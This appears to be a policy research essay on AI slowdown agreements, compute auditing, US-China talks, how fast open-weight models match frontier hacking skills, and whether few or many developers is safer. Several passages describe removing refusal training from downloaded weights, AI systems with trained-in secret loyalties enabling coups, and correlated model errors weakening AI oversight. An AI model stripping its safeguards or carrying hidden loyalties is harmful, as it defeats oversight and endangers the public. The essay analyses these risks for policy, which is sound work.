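Agreements among large groups are less stable because an honest member gets only 1/n of the market, while the reward for cheating stays the same. Flattening returns could help by shrinking that reward. If a slightly better model wins only half the market instead of all of it, an agreement can hold with about twice as many members.

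Fear of accidents also helps, since a disaster at one company could bring regulation or worse on all of them. But if racing destroyed 80% of each developer's income instead of half, an agreement with a 12-month detection time could hold among at most three developers, up from two. Cutting the detection time to three months raises the limit to nine.

These numbers are too optimistic if a cheater can gain a permanent advantage. The calculation assumes that the cheater's rivals can punish it by going back to competing on equal terms. They could not if a secret model had sped up the cheater's research enough to keep it ahead.

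Agreement is also easier because the chip supply is concentrated. Nvidia makes most of the world's advanced AI chips, and most of the computing power goes to the United States. A few governments and suppliers could therefore track much of the hardware without asking every developer. Some chips could still go untracked, as smuggling into China shows, and small developers are harder to track than large ones.

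### Verifying a slowdown through compute

The simplest rule would limit the size of a single training run, but it would now miss a lot of progress, because Anthropic has advanced the frontier with fairly small runs. A rule limiting all the compute a company uses to improve its models would be harder to avoid.

In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Dean and Larsen (2026) propose that each company keep a database of everything it runs on its chips, recording the chip-hours used and details such as the type of work, the user, the model and the data. The company would then publish the share of chip-hours that went to capabilities research. In their example, a slowdown cuts this share from 66% to 20%, and serving customers then takes 51%.

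The effect of such a cut depends on how much of the research AI does. By the research equation, cutting experimental compute to 20/66 of its former level would slow software progress to 58% of its former pace. If AI researchers did nearly all the work and the company also had to cut their number in proportion, the pace would fall to 30%. If outsiders kept their normal pace, signatories with a seven-month lead would stay ahead for 17 months at the 58% pace and 10 months at the 30% pace.

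Dean and Larsen concede that their basic method could not withstand companies determined to cheat. They think auditors could keep the error to about 6% with additional measures. If that means 6% of a company's total compute, a company that reported using 20% might be using 26%, which would still be a large cut from 66%.

Auditors also need a definition of capabilities research. A company could describe almost any experiment as safety work, and many experiments serve both purposes. In *How should we define "capabilities activities" for the purpose of pacing?*, Westover and Sheffield (2026) would rather count some harmless work than miss work that speeds up AI. They note that counting everything a company does would be simplest, but they propose narrower rules so that companies can use the remaining compute for safety research and outsiders keep access to models, which spreads power and information.

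Someone independent also has to examine the records. Anthropic has begun working with embedded evaluators, outsiders with access similar to an employee's. Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026) cautions that access alone does not make an evaluation useful. For example, Anthropic redacted key evidence from METR's report. A foreign government would have even less reason than other readers to trust a redacted report.

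### What developers proposed in late 2026

When Pachocki published OpenAI's pretraining losses in November, he also proposed that developers use loss, or perplexity, to set common limits. A developer would promise not to cross a limit until it had reached a given milestone in understanding and monitoring its models. Pachocki acknowledged, in a passage quoted by Mowshowitz, that publishing the losses shows competitors more clearly where OpenAI stands. Agreements depend on that kind of disclosure, but it can also make close rivals race harder.

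OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, took up the idea on 30 November. They want developers to agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability. These could loosen as safety methods improve and as people become more capable, but a developer would have to show adequate safeguards before passing each one. The first limit would depend on whether people can still monitor what models do. As Constantin points out, Altman and Brockman do not specify where that limit should be, who would check compliance or what would happen to a developer that broke it.

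On 4 December, Kaplan offered to work with OpenAI on shared measures, but objected to using loss as the basis for a limit. Loss doesn't capture what reinforcement learning adds, developers can easily game it, and a limit based on it would push them towards more reinforcement learning.

Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, estimated that among open-weight reasoning models built on base models of equal perplexity, capability rose 52% as fast as at the open-weight frontier, with a 95% interval of 35% to 75%. If this held for closed models, a cap on perplexity could at most roughly halve the speed of progress. An outsider progressing at full speed would then take about 15 months to catch signatories who started with a seven-month lead. Ivanov is unsure that the result would carry over, particularly if a cap made developers put all their effort into post-training.

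A fixed limit would also set leaders back more than followers. Leaders would have to stop when they reached it, while followers could continue until they caught up. If the limit rose after that, they would all restart from the same point. Giving up a lead to gain time may be worthwhile, but it is a lot to ask of a company that depends on having the best model.

### Declarations without limits

Governments and companies have found it easier to agree on testing and warnings than on speed. On 9 November, six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. The Next Web reported in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* that the signatories promised shared alerts about serious incidents and outside testing "where appropriate". They set no deadlines or common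 risk limits. The United States and China, the governments that matter most to a slowdown, did not sign. Nor did Google, one of the three leading American developers, or Meta.

Two weeks later, UN Secretary-General António Guterres called on countries to develop a global framework for managing AI risks, with independent oversight, within a year (Al Jazeera, *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year*). That is longer than the leading American companies could pause alone in any of the cases above, so a framework developed on that schedule would come too late to extend a pause that began now.

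The White House accord of September covers more of the leading American companies, but it is voluntary. In *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, Basu (2026) summed up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." The administration has considered giving it legal force, according to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*. That would make its audits more reliable but would not slow the companies down.

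### Talks between the United States and China

Presidents Donald Trump and Xi Jinping agreed in Washington in September 2026 to start a dialogue on AI's risks and benefits and set up a channel for reporting AI incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes announcements from both governments that are nearly identical, except that the White House calls the technology "super intelligence." According to *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026), Trump also said at the time that he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership.

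In November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he expected the United States and China to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) notes that neither government had yet explained who would staff the incident channel or what would happen after an alert.

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Xi called for the two countries to coordinate on safety and keep AI under human control, while Trump opposed global rules that could constrain the technology, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). They agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, but Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026) reports that neither side has explained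 how this will work. Their next meeting is due in mid-December, at the G20 summit in Miami.

China's government therefore sounds more willing than Washington to coordinate on safety. It also has more to gain, because a slowdown at the frontier helps the country that is behind. Letting foreigners verify what Chinese developers do would be a better test of its position, but none of the measures announced so far includes inspections.

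The Chinese developer Z.ai, then called Zhipu AI, accepted limits in principle when it signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul in May 2024. The signatories promised to set thresholds for intolerable risk and not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below them. But each company sets its own thresholds, so the promise does not require any of them to slow down.

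The US Commerce Department tightened its chip controls in the week of the Shenzhen summit. Bessent describes an American technological lead as the best defence against dangerous Chinese models used in cyberattacks (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). Tighter controls could lengthen a pause by slowing developers outside it, but they also give China a reason to see safety talks as another way of holding it back.

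### Models that are already public

A developer cannot recall an open-weight model, even if an agreement requires it. Once people have downloaded the weights, the developer cannot delete the copies, find out who has them or force anyone to install new safeguards.

People can also keep improving a released model through post-training, as DeepSeek probably did with V4 Pro. So even if an agreement stopped all new pretraining, people could still improve the best released models, and Ivanov's estimate suggests that the gains could be substantial.

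An agreement could still cover the next release. Developers could promise to finish certain tests before publishing a model's parameters, or to wait while others repaired the software flaws the model can find. An agreement could also cover the companies that host large models. Kimi K3 is so large that most people who use it depend on a host, and a host can refuse customers and watch for misuse. Controls on hosts would not stop a government or a well-funded group with its own chips.

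### Should the leaders act first?

Amodei argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that the leading developers should slow down without stopping. He calls a pause infeasible and undesirable, partly because he does not want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first. He wants democratic governments and companies to set the pace together while the United States seeks coordination with China and keeps its export controls. The laws he proposes include a speed limit to prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build their successors without human involvement.

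There is a good case for the leaders to act before every country agrees. Their lead does nothing for safety unless they use some of it, and it could run out before a wider agreement is reached. Leaders that act first can also work out the audits and definitions that such an agreement would need. And because followers learn from the leaders, slowing the leaders might slow the followers too.

An open-ended slowdown would let outsiders, who may test their models less, take the lead, but a limited one need not. Signatories with a seven-month lead could give up five months of it, return to full speed and still be two months ahead. This plan could fail if they misjudge their lead. If four of the seven months came from unreleased models that turned out to add nothing, the real lead would be three months, and the same plan would leave them two months behind.

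Signatories could reduce that danger by agreeing to speed up again if an outsider came within a set distance of their capabilities. They would need to test outsiders' models promptly and privately, since public scores can arrive late and developers can train for public tests. The rule would also weaken the incentive to build adequate safeguards, because a developer that lacked them could still return to full speed once an outsider got close enough.

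## How fast do dangerous capabilities reach everyone?

A criminal who wants to break into a poorly defended network only needs a model that is good enough, while a company choosing a model may keep paying for the best one. This kind of hacking is a *threshold capability*, meaning that most of the harm becomes possible once a model reaches a fixed level of skill. Leading developers reach that level first, but improving their models further neither removes the harm nor stops others from reaching the same level. How long the others take depends on how many months they are behind the leaders, and flattening returns do not shorten that lag.

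### Two effects of cheaper training

*Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) separates two effects of better chips and algorithms. The *access effect* lowers the cost of training a model to a given level of performance. The *performance effect* raises the performance a developer can get from a given budget. Both ideas come from *Social and Governance Implications of Improved Data Efficiency* (Tucker and colleagues, 2020), which applied them to training data instead of compute.

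The access effect can be large. Training an image classifier to 93% accuracy on a standard test cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021. The cost fell about 3.8-fold a year, close to the 3.9-fold yearly gain assumed earlier for the developer with $1,000. Suppose a dangerous ability first appears in a model that cost $100 million to train, and the cost of training a model with that ability then falls 3.9-fold a year. The table shows how long developers with smaller fixed budgets would have to wait before they could train one.

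| Training budget | Wait |
|---|---|
| $10 million | 1.7 years |
| $1 million | 3.4 years |
| $10,000 | 6.8 years |

The performance effect keeps the leader ahead. When the developer with $10 million reaches the first dangerous ability, the leader's $100 million buys ten times as much effective compute as it did when the leader reached that ability. The leader's models may already have a second dangerous ability, and the leader may not have noticed, because developers can miss such abilities if they don't test for them thoroughly.

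These waits apply only to people who train their own models. Downloading a model instead shortens the wait from years to months. Everyone else therefore gets the ability when the strongest developer that publishes its weights releases a model that has it.

Flattening returns matter more for defence. Pilz and colleagues suggest that leaders could use their better models to find and fix weaknesses before people with weaker models exploit them. If returns diminish quickly, the defender's model will be only slightly better than the attacker's. Leaders could still run more copies, but the outcome would depend heavily on whether the technology favours attack or defence.

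### How far behind are open-weight models at hacking?

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) has tested models' hacking skills since 2023. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from July 2026, puts leading open-weight models four to seven months behind the frontier in these skills. The same team had measured a lag of six to ten months for open-weight models released between January and September 2025.

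AISI gave each model five attempts at each of 70 short tasks. The easiest suit a technically minded beginner, and the hardest usually require more than ten years' experience. At every level of difficulty, Z.ai's GLM-5.2, from June, did about as well as the best closed models from February. DeepSeek V4 Pro matched a model five months older.

The longer lag comes from a simulated company network, where a full attack has 32 steps and would take an expert about 20 hours. Over ten runs, GLM-5.2 got about as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. AISI considers this weaker evidence because it used only a few such networks, and because a model may stall from poor long-term planning rather than a lack of hacking skill. AISI also made no special effort to maximize the open models' performance, so the true lag may be slightly shorter.

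Epoch AI's October estimate of the lag is six to seven months. *Open-weight models trail closed models in cyber capabilities by 6–7 months* (Lee and Barry, 2026) uses a version of the Epoch Capabilities Index that covers only hacking tests. The best open-weight model, GLM-5.3, scored 160, between GPT-5.4 from March (157) and GPT-5.5 from April (162). Epoch AI cautions that some of the scores come from only a few tests. It measured the lag back from October, more than a month after GLM-5.3's release, whereas AISI compared release dates, so the two estimates are closer than they look.

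A third group, Lyptus Research, measured the length of the hacking tasks that models can complete. It found that open models were about 5.7 months behind the frontier, according to the technology site The Decoder. The length of task that frontier models can complete has also doubled every 5.7 months since 2024, so open models could handle tasks about half as long.

Attackers may be able to make up some of that difference by letting a model work longer. In the Lyptus tests, a fivefold increase in tokens raised GPT-5.3 Codex's task length from 3.1 hours to 10.5, about as much as ten months of progress at the recent rate would. Tokens from open models are also cheap. AISI estimates that a run of 100 million tokens costs $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro and about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5. But extra tokens don't always help. On the simulated network, V4 Pro had the same token limit as the closed models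 but got less far than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older.

### The jump in April 2026

Models that are only a few months behind can be much less capable. *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* (Shen, 2026) reports that Kimi K3 scored 32.2% in a British and American study in July, while the top American models averaged 76.2%. CAISI thought GLM-5.2 was probably the best open-weight model at hacking when it came out, but significantly less capable than the strongest closed American models.

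The difference was so large partly because the frontier had just jumped. Epoch AI estimates that Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April, was about seven months ahead of the earlier trend in hacking ability. If that trend had continued and followers had stayed four to seven months behind it, they would have needed 11 to 14 months to match Mythos Preview. In July, AISI warned that it could not predict from its results whether open-weight models would repeat the jump.

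One of them apparently did so in about seven months. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026), published on 8 December, compares Moonshot's model with the June version of Mythos on three new simulated networks. On a small company network with basic protections, Kimi completed the attack in three of ten attempts and Mythos 5 in two, according to Faisal's *Open-Weight Kimi K3.1 Pro Matches Claude Mythos 5 in UK Cyber Tests* (2026). Moonshot released its model about four and a half months after Mythos 5 came out and published the weights on 4 November, almost five months after Mythos 5.

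Three successes in ten attempts and two in ten are statistically indistinguishable, and a real difference could have gone unnoticed. AISI also did not test how well Kimi K3.1 Pro turns software flaws into working attacks, which was one of Mythos Preview's main advances. Epoch's index mostly measures that skill, and GLM-5.3 still scored five points below Mythos Preview on it in October. Open-weight models may have caught up in attacking networks but not in turning flaws into working attacks.

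### From data centres to home computers

Most people who use a very large open-weight model still depend on a hosting company, which can refuse to serve them or monitor their use. Nobody can do either once a model with similar abilities fits on a home computer.

In August 2025, Epoch AI found that models small enough to run on a consumer graphics card matched the performance of the best models within a year. Epoch's later studies of open-weight models do not repeat the measurement, so it is unclear whether the delay has changed. If the same delay applied to hacking, then for roughly five to eight months anyone could download a model of a given strength, but few could run it privately.

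The delay could well be longer for hacking, because small models' scores drop more on some tests than on others, as they did for the smaller versions of R1. But a determined group that can rent or buy enough data-centre chips does not have to wait for consumer hardware.

### Why safeguards on open weights don't last

A company that sells access to a closed model can screen requests, ban users, repair safeguards that fail and withdraw the model. Most of these protections are separate programs that run on the company's computers, so someone who runs a downloaded model does not have to use them.

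Developers also train models to refuse dangerous requests. That training changes the model's parameters, and anyone who has the parameters can change them again with more training. The dangerous capability remains in the model, so the user only has to remove the refusals. AISI describes refusal training as often easily reversible and says safeguards barely hindered its tests on open-weight models. Kimi K3.1 Pro did not refuse any of the tasks in the December tests.

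A developer could instead try to keep the dangerous skill out of the model. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Moonshot cut hacking data before it released the model's weights. In principle this safeguard is harder to undo, because users would have to teach the model something it had never learned. But the model matched Mythos 5 on AISI's networks. It might have done better with the missing data, but the result suggests that a model can learn much of the skill needed for hacking from ordinary programming and computer work.

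### What attackers have done so far

On 24 November 2026, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reported "a marked rise" since September in attacks that used AI. *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) quotes the agency as saying that hacking software is now widely available and that attackers combine it with "cheap, capable open models or illegal API resellers." The resellers provide unauthorised access to closed models, so open weights are only part of the problem. The agency did not say how many attackers used open models and how many used resellers.

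AI agents work faster and search more thoroughly than human attackers, and they cost little to run. But the NCSC had not seen them exploit any new kind of weakness, and it believes ordinary good security practice would prevent nearly all the attacks it had seen. The agents also make a lot of noise on a network, which makes them easy to detect, although future tools may be stealthier.

We would expect attacks like these from a threshold capability. An attacker does not need the best model to break in through a forgotten password, and a cheap one can look for forgotten passwords at thousands of organisations. So the number of victims can rise even if the NCSC's advice is correct, because many organisations don't follow it.

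### Biology

AISI warns against generalizing from its hacking results to other dangerous skills. Biology differs from hacking in several ways, one of which is that it requires physical work. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* finds that models outperform PhD-level experts at answering open-ended questions, writing laboratory protocols and troubleshooting experiments. A beginner may still be unable to carry out the models' advice.

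*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong et al., 2026) reports a randomised trial of AI assistance with 153 novices in a real laboratory. Help from AI made no significant difference to whether they completed a core set of tasks. The result does not rule out a modest benefit, and people with some training might gain more than novices.

The trial used models from mid-2025. Open-weight models have since passed that level, at least in general ability. Kimi K3 scores about seven points higher on the Epoch Capabilities Index than GPT-5 (August 2025). The trial is therefore somewhat reassuring about the models anyone can download today, but it is much weaker evidence about the closed models of late 2026, which open-weight developers will probably match in 2027.

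The public may get no warning period for some biological tools. Pilz and colleagues note that the protein-structure program AlphaFold took about a thousandth of GPT-3's training compute. A small group could train a specialised model with that little compute, without waiting for a large developer to go first. Pilz and colleagues also doubt that a better model would be much of a defence here, since even a very capable protein model might not find a cure for a toxin designed with a weaker one.

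### A buffer for defenders

Helen Toner, a policy researcher at Georgetown University, calls the time between when an ability first appears and when it becomes widely available an "adaptation buffer". In *Nonproliferation Is the Wrong Approach to AI Misuse* (2025), Toner argues that governments should use this time to prepare, because trying to stop the spread altogether is unrealistic.

In April 2026, Anthropic limited the release of Mythos Preview to selected organisations, under a programme called Project Glasswing, so that they could find and repair flaws in important software. Lambert (2026), in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, quotes the company's reason: "it will not be long before such capabilities proliferate," possibly to people who would not use them safely.

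The organisations selected for the limited release had almost seven months with the model before Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro. Everyone else had less than five months, because they could not use a similarly strong model until Anthropic released Fable 5 in June. A limited release therefore gives the most time to prepare to the organisations that receive the model, which may not be the ones that most need help.

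Lambert thinks people exaggerated the danger. In early autumn he argued that the world would have been "more or less fine" if Mythos had been open-weight in April. He cited GLM-5.3, which had reached a similar level and had been available for over a month without much visible harm. He became less sure in late October, after a wave of critical software flaws was disclosed, but he largely stood by the argument.

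His evidence does not settle the question. GLM-5.3 scored slightly below Mythos Preview on Epoch's index. More importantly, defenders had spent months using Mythos to repair software before GLM-5.3 came out. A quiet September could mean that the model was never very dangerous or that the repairs had worked, and it is hard to tell which without knowing what attackers would have found with it in April.

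### Is four to seven months enough?

Defenders have to find flaws, write fixes and install them. The first two steps have become much faster. Martin (2026) reports in *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* that large suppliers now fix hundreds of flaws in a single update, and that the developers of the Linux kernel, the core of a widely used operating system, fixed more than a thousand in one month.

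Installing the fixes can take much longer. Suppose an organisation updates half of its remaining vulnerable machines every month. About 6% are still vulnerable after four months and under 1% after seven. If another organisation takes six months to update half of its remaining vulnerable machines, 63% are still vulnerable after four months and 45% after seven. The buffer is far too short for the second organisation. It is probably long enough for the first, although an attacker may need only one vulnerable machine.

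Open-weight models can help defenders too. Clem Delangue, who runs the AI platform Hugging Face, says in The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* that the systems that stop one attack can fend off millions more. Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself. Papadatos, a critic of releasing dangerous models openly, calls Delangue's claim overstated and points out that a ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week, while a hospital cannot. Delangue's approach works for organisations with the staff to set it up. The NCSC's David Chismon expects AI to help attackers more than defenders in the short term, because automated defences are not yet reliable.

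For some attacks, the length of the buffer hardly matters. Software developers often publish a security fix before it reaches users, and the published fix shows where the flaw is. In *AI can turn security fixes into working exploits* (Ament, Edelman and colleagues, 2026), GLM-5.3 used such fixes to produce working attacks on six recent versions of the Firefox browser for about $1,000 each. The researchers ran the experiment offline and could not repeat it with Chrome. As Lambert notes, an attacker would also have to get people to visit a malicious website. But every new fix creates a new opportunity, so repairing old flaws in advance does not help. Developers have to shorten the delay before updates reach users. Epoch AI says this delay is also a problem for phones and internet routers.

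The next abilities to spread may also defeat defences that work today. On 1 December, AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reported that two OpenAI models, with their hacking safeguards turned off, had broken into a well-protected simulated network in every completed run. AISI had not planted any way in. Kimi K3.1 Pro and Mythos 5 failed on the same network. No one was actively defending any of AISI's networks, so a real network could be harder to attack.

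According to Faisal, AISI expects open-weight models to reach today's closed frontier during 2027. The NCSC responded to the result with a warning to all organisations, *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026). KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026) summarises the NCSC's advice as connecting fewer systems to the internet and installing fixes within hours. An organisation that takes months to install a fix would have to start changing how it works now to be ready before open-weight models match today's closed ones.

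## Is it safer to have few or many near-frontier developers?

If followers stay only a few months behind the leaders, many developers will soon have models that could do serious harm. Some researchers think each additional developer increases the chance of disaster. Others worry more about a single developer or government becoming too powerful for any rival to resist. A simple calculation can include both risks, and whether it favors few or many developers depends heavily on how often different developers' systems fail in the same way.

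### One failure is enough

Suppose each developer has a 2% chance of causing a catastrophe over some period, independently of the others, and nobody can stop a catastrophe once it starts. With n developers, the chance of at least one catastrophe is 1 − 0.98^n, which is 9.6% for five developers and 33% for twenty. Twenty developers would be as safe as five only if each cut its risk to about 0.5%.

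Developers are not equally careful, and the least careful one can account for most of the combined risk. Four developers with a 2% risk each and one with a 20% risk have a combined risk of 26%, about the same as fifteen developers at 2% each. Excluding the reckless one would lower the total to 8%, so the number of developers is a poor guide to the combined risk unless they are similarly careful. Each developer's risk may also rise with the number of rivals if competition makes them less careful.

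Having many developers also gives a thief more targets, and breaking into any one of them could be enough to steal a dangerous model. Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), a research note on artificial general intelligence (AGI), points out that a single merged project would have fewer systems to protect and more money to spend on security. But it would also attract more determined attacks, so the note does not conclude that merging would make theft less likely.

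### The unilateralist's curse

Extra developers can be dangerous even if all of them mean well. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, imagine a group in which any member can take an action that affects everyone, such as publishing a dangerous discovery. Each member estimates the action's value to the world and acts if the estimate is positive. The estimates contain random errors, so the most optimistic member decides for everyone.

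Suppose the action's true value is −1 and the errors are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1. A single member mistakenly takes the action 16% of the time. The chance that at least one member does so is about 50% with four members and 97% with twenty.

Publishing a model's weights fits this description well, since one developer can do it alone and nobody can undo it. The curse also applies in reverse when any one member of a group can block something useful, as when a treaty needs every signature. Having more developers near the frontier therefore makes both a mistaken release and a mistaken veto more likely.

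Members can protect themselves without talking to each other by acting only if their estimate is well above zero. Under the paper's assumptions, the best threshold for four members is 1, which cuts the chance of a mistake in the example from 50% to 9%. If the action is good, with a true value of +1, someone still acts 94% of the time. A majority vote also works, reducing the chance of a mistake with five members from 58% to 3%.

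Bostrom and colleagues concede that history does not clearly favour such restraint, because much of what people now call progress came from mavericks whom most of their contemporaries opposed. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* builds its objection on this concession. Bostrom and colleagues reply that people may remember the successes better than the failures, and that past societies may have discouraged independent action too much for other reasons. A more practical limit for open weights is that the curse applies mainly to the first release at a given level of ability, since restraint by other developers achieves little once one has published a dangerous model.

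### Bostrom's urn

Bostrom (2019), in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most so far have been white (beneficial) or grey (mixed), but a black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. The hypothesis is that continued technological development will at some point make devastation extremely likely, unless the world becomes much better at policing individuals and at making states cooperate. Bostrom defines devastation as destruction at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's population or a halving of world output for more than a decade. He leaves open whether the hypothesis is true.

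It is tempting to conclude that fewer developers would mean fewer draws. But Bostrom describes several kinds of black ball, and the number of developers matters differently for each:

- Some would let an individual or small group cause mass destruction. Here the number of people who can use the technology matters more than the number who develop it, and a single open-weight release could reach all of them.
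- Some would reward powerful actors for doing something devastating, such as striking first in a war. Two rivals are enough for that.
- Some would tempt millions of people to do a little damage each, as with carbon emissions.
- Some would carry a hidden risk that even a perfectly coordinated world would fail to notice. Merging all developers into one would not remove it.

Partial restrictions may also achieve less than expected. Bostrom suggests that halving the number of people willing to cause mass destruction would reduce the first kind of risk by only 5% or 10%, because one such person is enough if the technology is sufficiently destructive.

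Bostrom's general remedy is intensive surveillance and strong global governance. He acknowledges that a bad ideology or a small interest group could capture a world government and might never lose control of it. In the paper, he does not judge whether the remedy would be worth that risk.

### What rivals protect against

The risk of concentrating power is central to the case for many developers. It leads Forethought to conclude, tentatively, that merging Western AGI projects would probably do more harm than good. A company with competitors has to sell its best models to keep up, so the rest of society gets access to advanced AI. A monopolist could keep its best models to itself. It would also work more closely with the government, leaving fewer independent institutions able to resist either.

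*AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025), also published by Forethought, describes how a small group could use this position to seize power. Coups have traditionally needed the cooperation of soldiers and officials, who can refuse. AI systems that replaced them might obey one leader or have secret loyalties trained into them. Rival developers would have the expertise to find such loyalties and a reason to expose them.

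Having several companies offers less protection if one government can command them all, or if one company is far ahead with models it has not released. A monopoly could also be set up with legal limits and outside checks, but Forethought doubts that these would be as reliable as competition, because a powerful project could later ignore them.

The answer depends on how likely one thinks other disasters are. The note puts the chance of catastrophe from misaligned AI, AI that pursues goals its developers did not intend, below 10%. It acknowledges that a high enough risk of AI takeover, or of world-ending technologies spreading, could outweigh the danger of concentrated power.

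In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that trying to keep AI in a few hands makes society less resilient because it creates single points of failure. They would put most defences outside the model, for example in email filters that catch fraudulent messages whether a person or an AI wrote them. In *My techno-optimism* (2023), Vitalik Buterin, who co-founded the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, proposes "defensive acceleration", which means speeding up technologies that favour defenders, such as secure software and systems that clean indoor air.

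Bostrom supports a similar principle, but warns that it cannot solve the problem if attack keeps its advantage over defense no matter how far technology advances. Narayanan and Kapoor's approach is strongest against harms that society can survive and learn from, and much weaker against a single catastrophe from which it could not recover.

### The worst, the average or the best system

The weakest-link argument assumes that the worst system determines the outcome, but for other dangers the best system does. If an AI system attacks a power grid, it may be enough for one other system to detect and stop the attack. If 19 other systems each have an independent 20% chance of stopping an attack, at least one succeeds 98.6% of the time. But if they all succeed or fail together, the chance stays at 20%.

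The next table combines the two arguments. In it, each developer has a 2% chance of causing an attack, and each of the other developers' systems has a 20% chance of stopping it.

| Developers | At least one attack | At least one successful attack, if defenders fail independently | At least one successful attack, if defenders fail together |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | 2% | 2% |
| 5 | 9.6% | 4.0% | 7.7% |
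| 20 | 33% | 0.6% | 28% |

With independent defenders, twenty developers are safer than one, but five are more dangerous than either. Five developers cause more attacks than one and have too few defenders to stop most of them. Having n developers is safer than having one only if the others stop all but about one in n attacks. For twenty developers, that means stopping about 95% of attacks. If the 19 defenders all succeed or fail together in just 5% of attacks, twenty developers are no longer safer than one.

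These numbers leave out any abuse of power by a lone developer. They also assume that a lone developer would be exactly as careful as each of the twenty, and that defenders get a chance to respond. For an engineered virus that has already spread, the second column may be the relevant one.

Some harms, such as wrongful rejections when employers use AI to screen job applicants, depend more on the quality of the typical model than on that of the best or worst. Variety still helps, because one model may approve an applicant whom another wrongly rejects.

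### Do different models make the same mistakes?

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) tested how often models choose the same wrong answer, using multiple-choice results for 71 models from one public leaderboard and 349 from another. On the first leaderboard, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked wrong answers at random. On the second, which had more options per question, the figures were 42% and 13%.

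Some wrong answers are more tempting than others, and people would often choose the same ones too, so random guessing is a weak baseline for judging how often models make the same mistakes. It is more worrying that accurate models agreed more often on their errors, even when they had different developers and designs. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) also reports that models' mistakes become more similar as their capabilities increase. Models that grade other models give higher scores to those that resemble them, so a company that uses a rival's model to check its own may get a less independent opinion than it expects.

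Kim and colleagues also simulated job applications in which each of 20 firms interviewed the top quarter of applicants. If the firms had ranked people independently at random, only 0.3% would have received no interview. When each firm used a randomly chosen language model, about 20% received none. Some of these applicants were presumably unsuitable for the job, so not every shared rejection was a mistake, but the experiment shows that even 20 models can offer little protection to someone they all underrate.

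Forecasting gives an even higher estimate. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found an average correlation of 0.77 between the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions. Human forecasters' errors typically have correlations of 0.1 to 0.3, but that figure comes from earlier research, so the comparison is rough. If the three models are equally accurate, averaging their forecasts is only as good as averaging those of 1.2 independent forecasters. Part of the models' correlation also reflects events that nobody could have predicted.

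None of these studies measured how models fail when they defend a network or oversee another AI system, and Raman and colleagues' leaderboard study found that developers' strengths still differ. But together the studies make it implausible that different developers' models fail fully independently, and the case for twenty developers as a defence depends on their failures being close to independent.

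### Does distillation make them more alike?

Followers that train on a leader's output could copy its mistakes along with its skills. In *How Is Uncertainty Propagated in Knowledge Distillation?* (2026), 20 student models distilled from one teacher all closely resembled it and hardly differed from each other. But they had started from identical parameters, whereas real followers build on different base models. *Distillation Traps and Guards* (2026) reports that overconfidence can also pass from teacher to student.

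Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents Look the Same*, looked for signs of copying in commercial models. They gave 18 models customer-service tasks and recorded which optional steps each one took. To cancel a flight, for example, every agent has to use the cancellation tool, but only some look up the reservation first. Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking made the same optional choices as Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 82.6% of cases, compared with 81.0% for Anthropic's own Claude Opus 4.1 and 71.3% for GPT-5.

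This fits Anthropic's accusation that Moonshot distilled Anthropic's models, but does not prove it, since similar training data could also produce similar habits. In a controlled test, distillation made a student model behave more like its teacher and less like an unrelated model. But a shared habit of double-checking reservations does not show that models share a dangerous flaw.

Other evidence suggests that student models copy their teachers imperfectly. *Hán Dān Xué Bù (Mimicry) or Qīng Chū Yú Lán (Mastery)?* (2026) compared the amount of reasoning that models devote to different kinds of problem, and found that students of DeepSeek-R1 did not closely follow R1's pattern. *Repairing the Trustworthiness of Distilled Language Models* (2026) notes that distillation can change a model's fairness and social biases without affecting its ordinary test scores.

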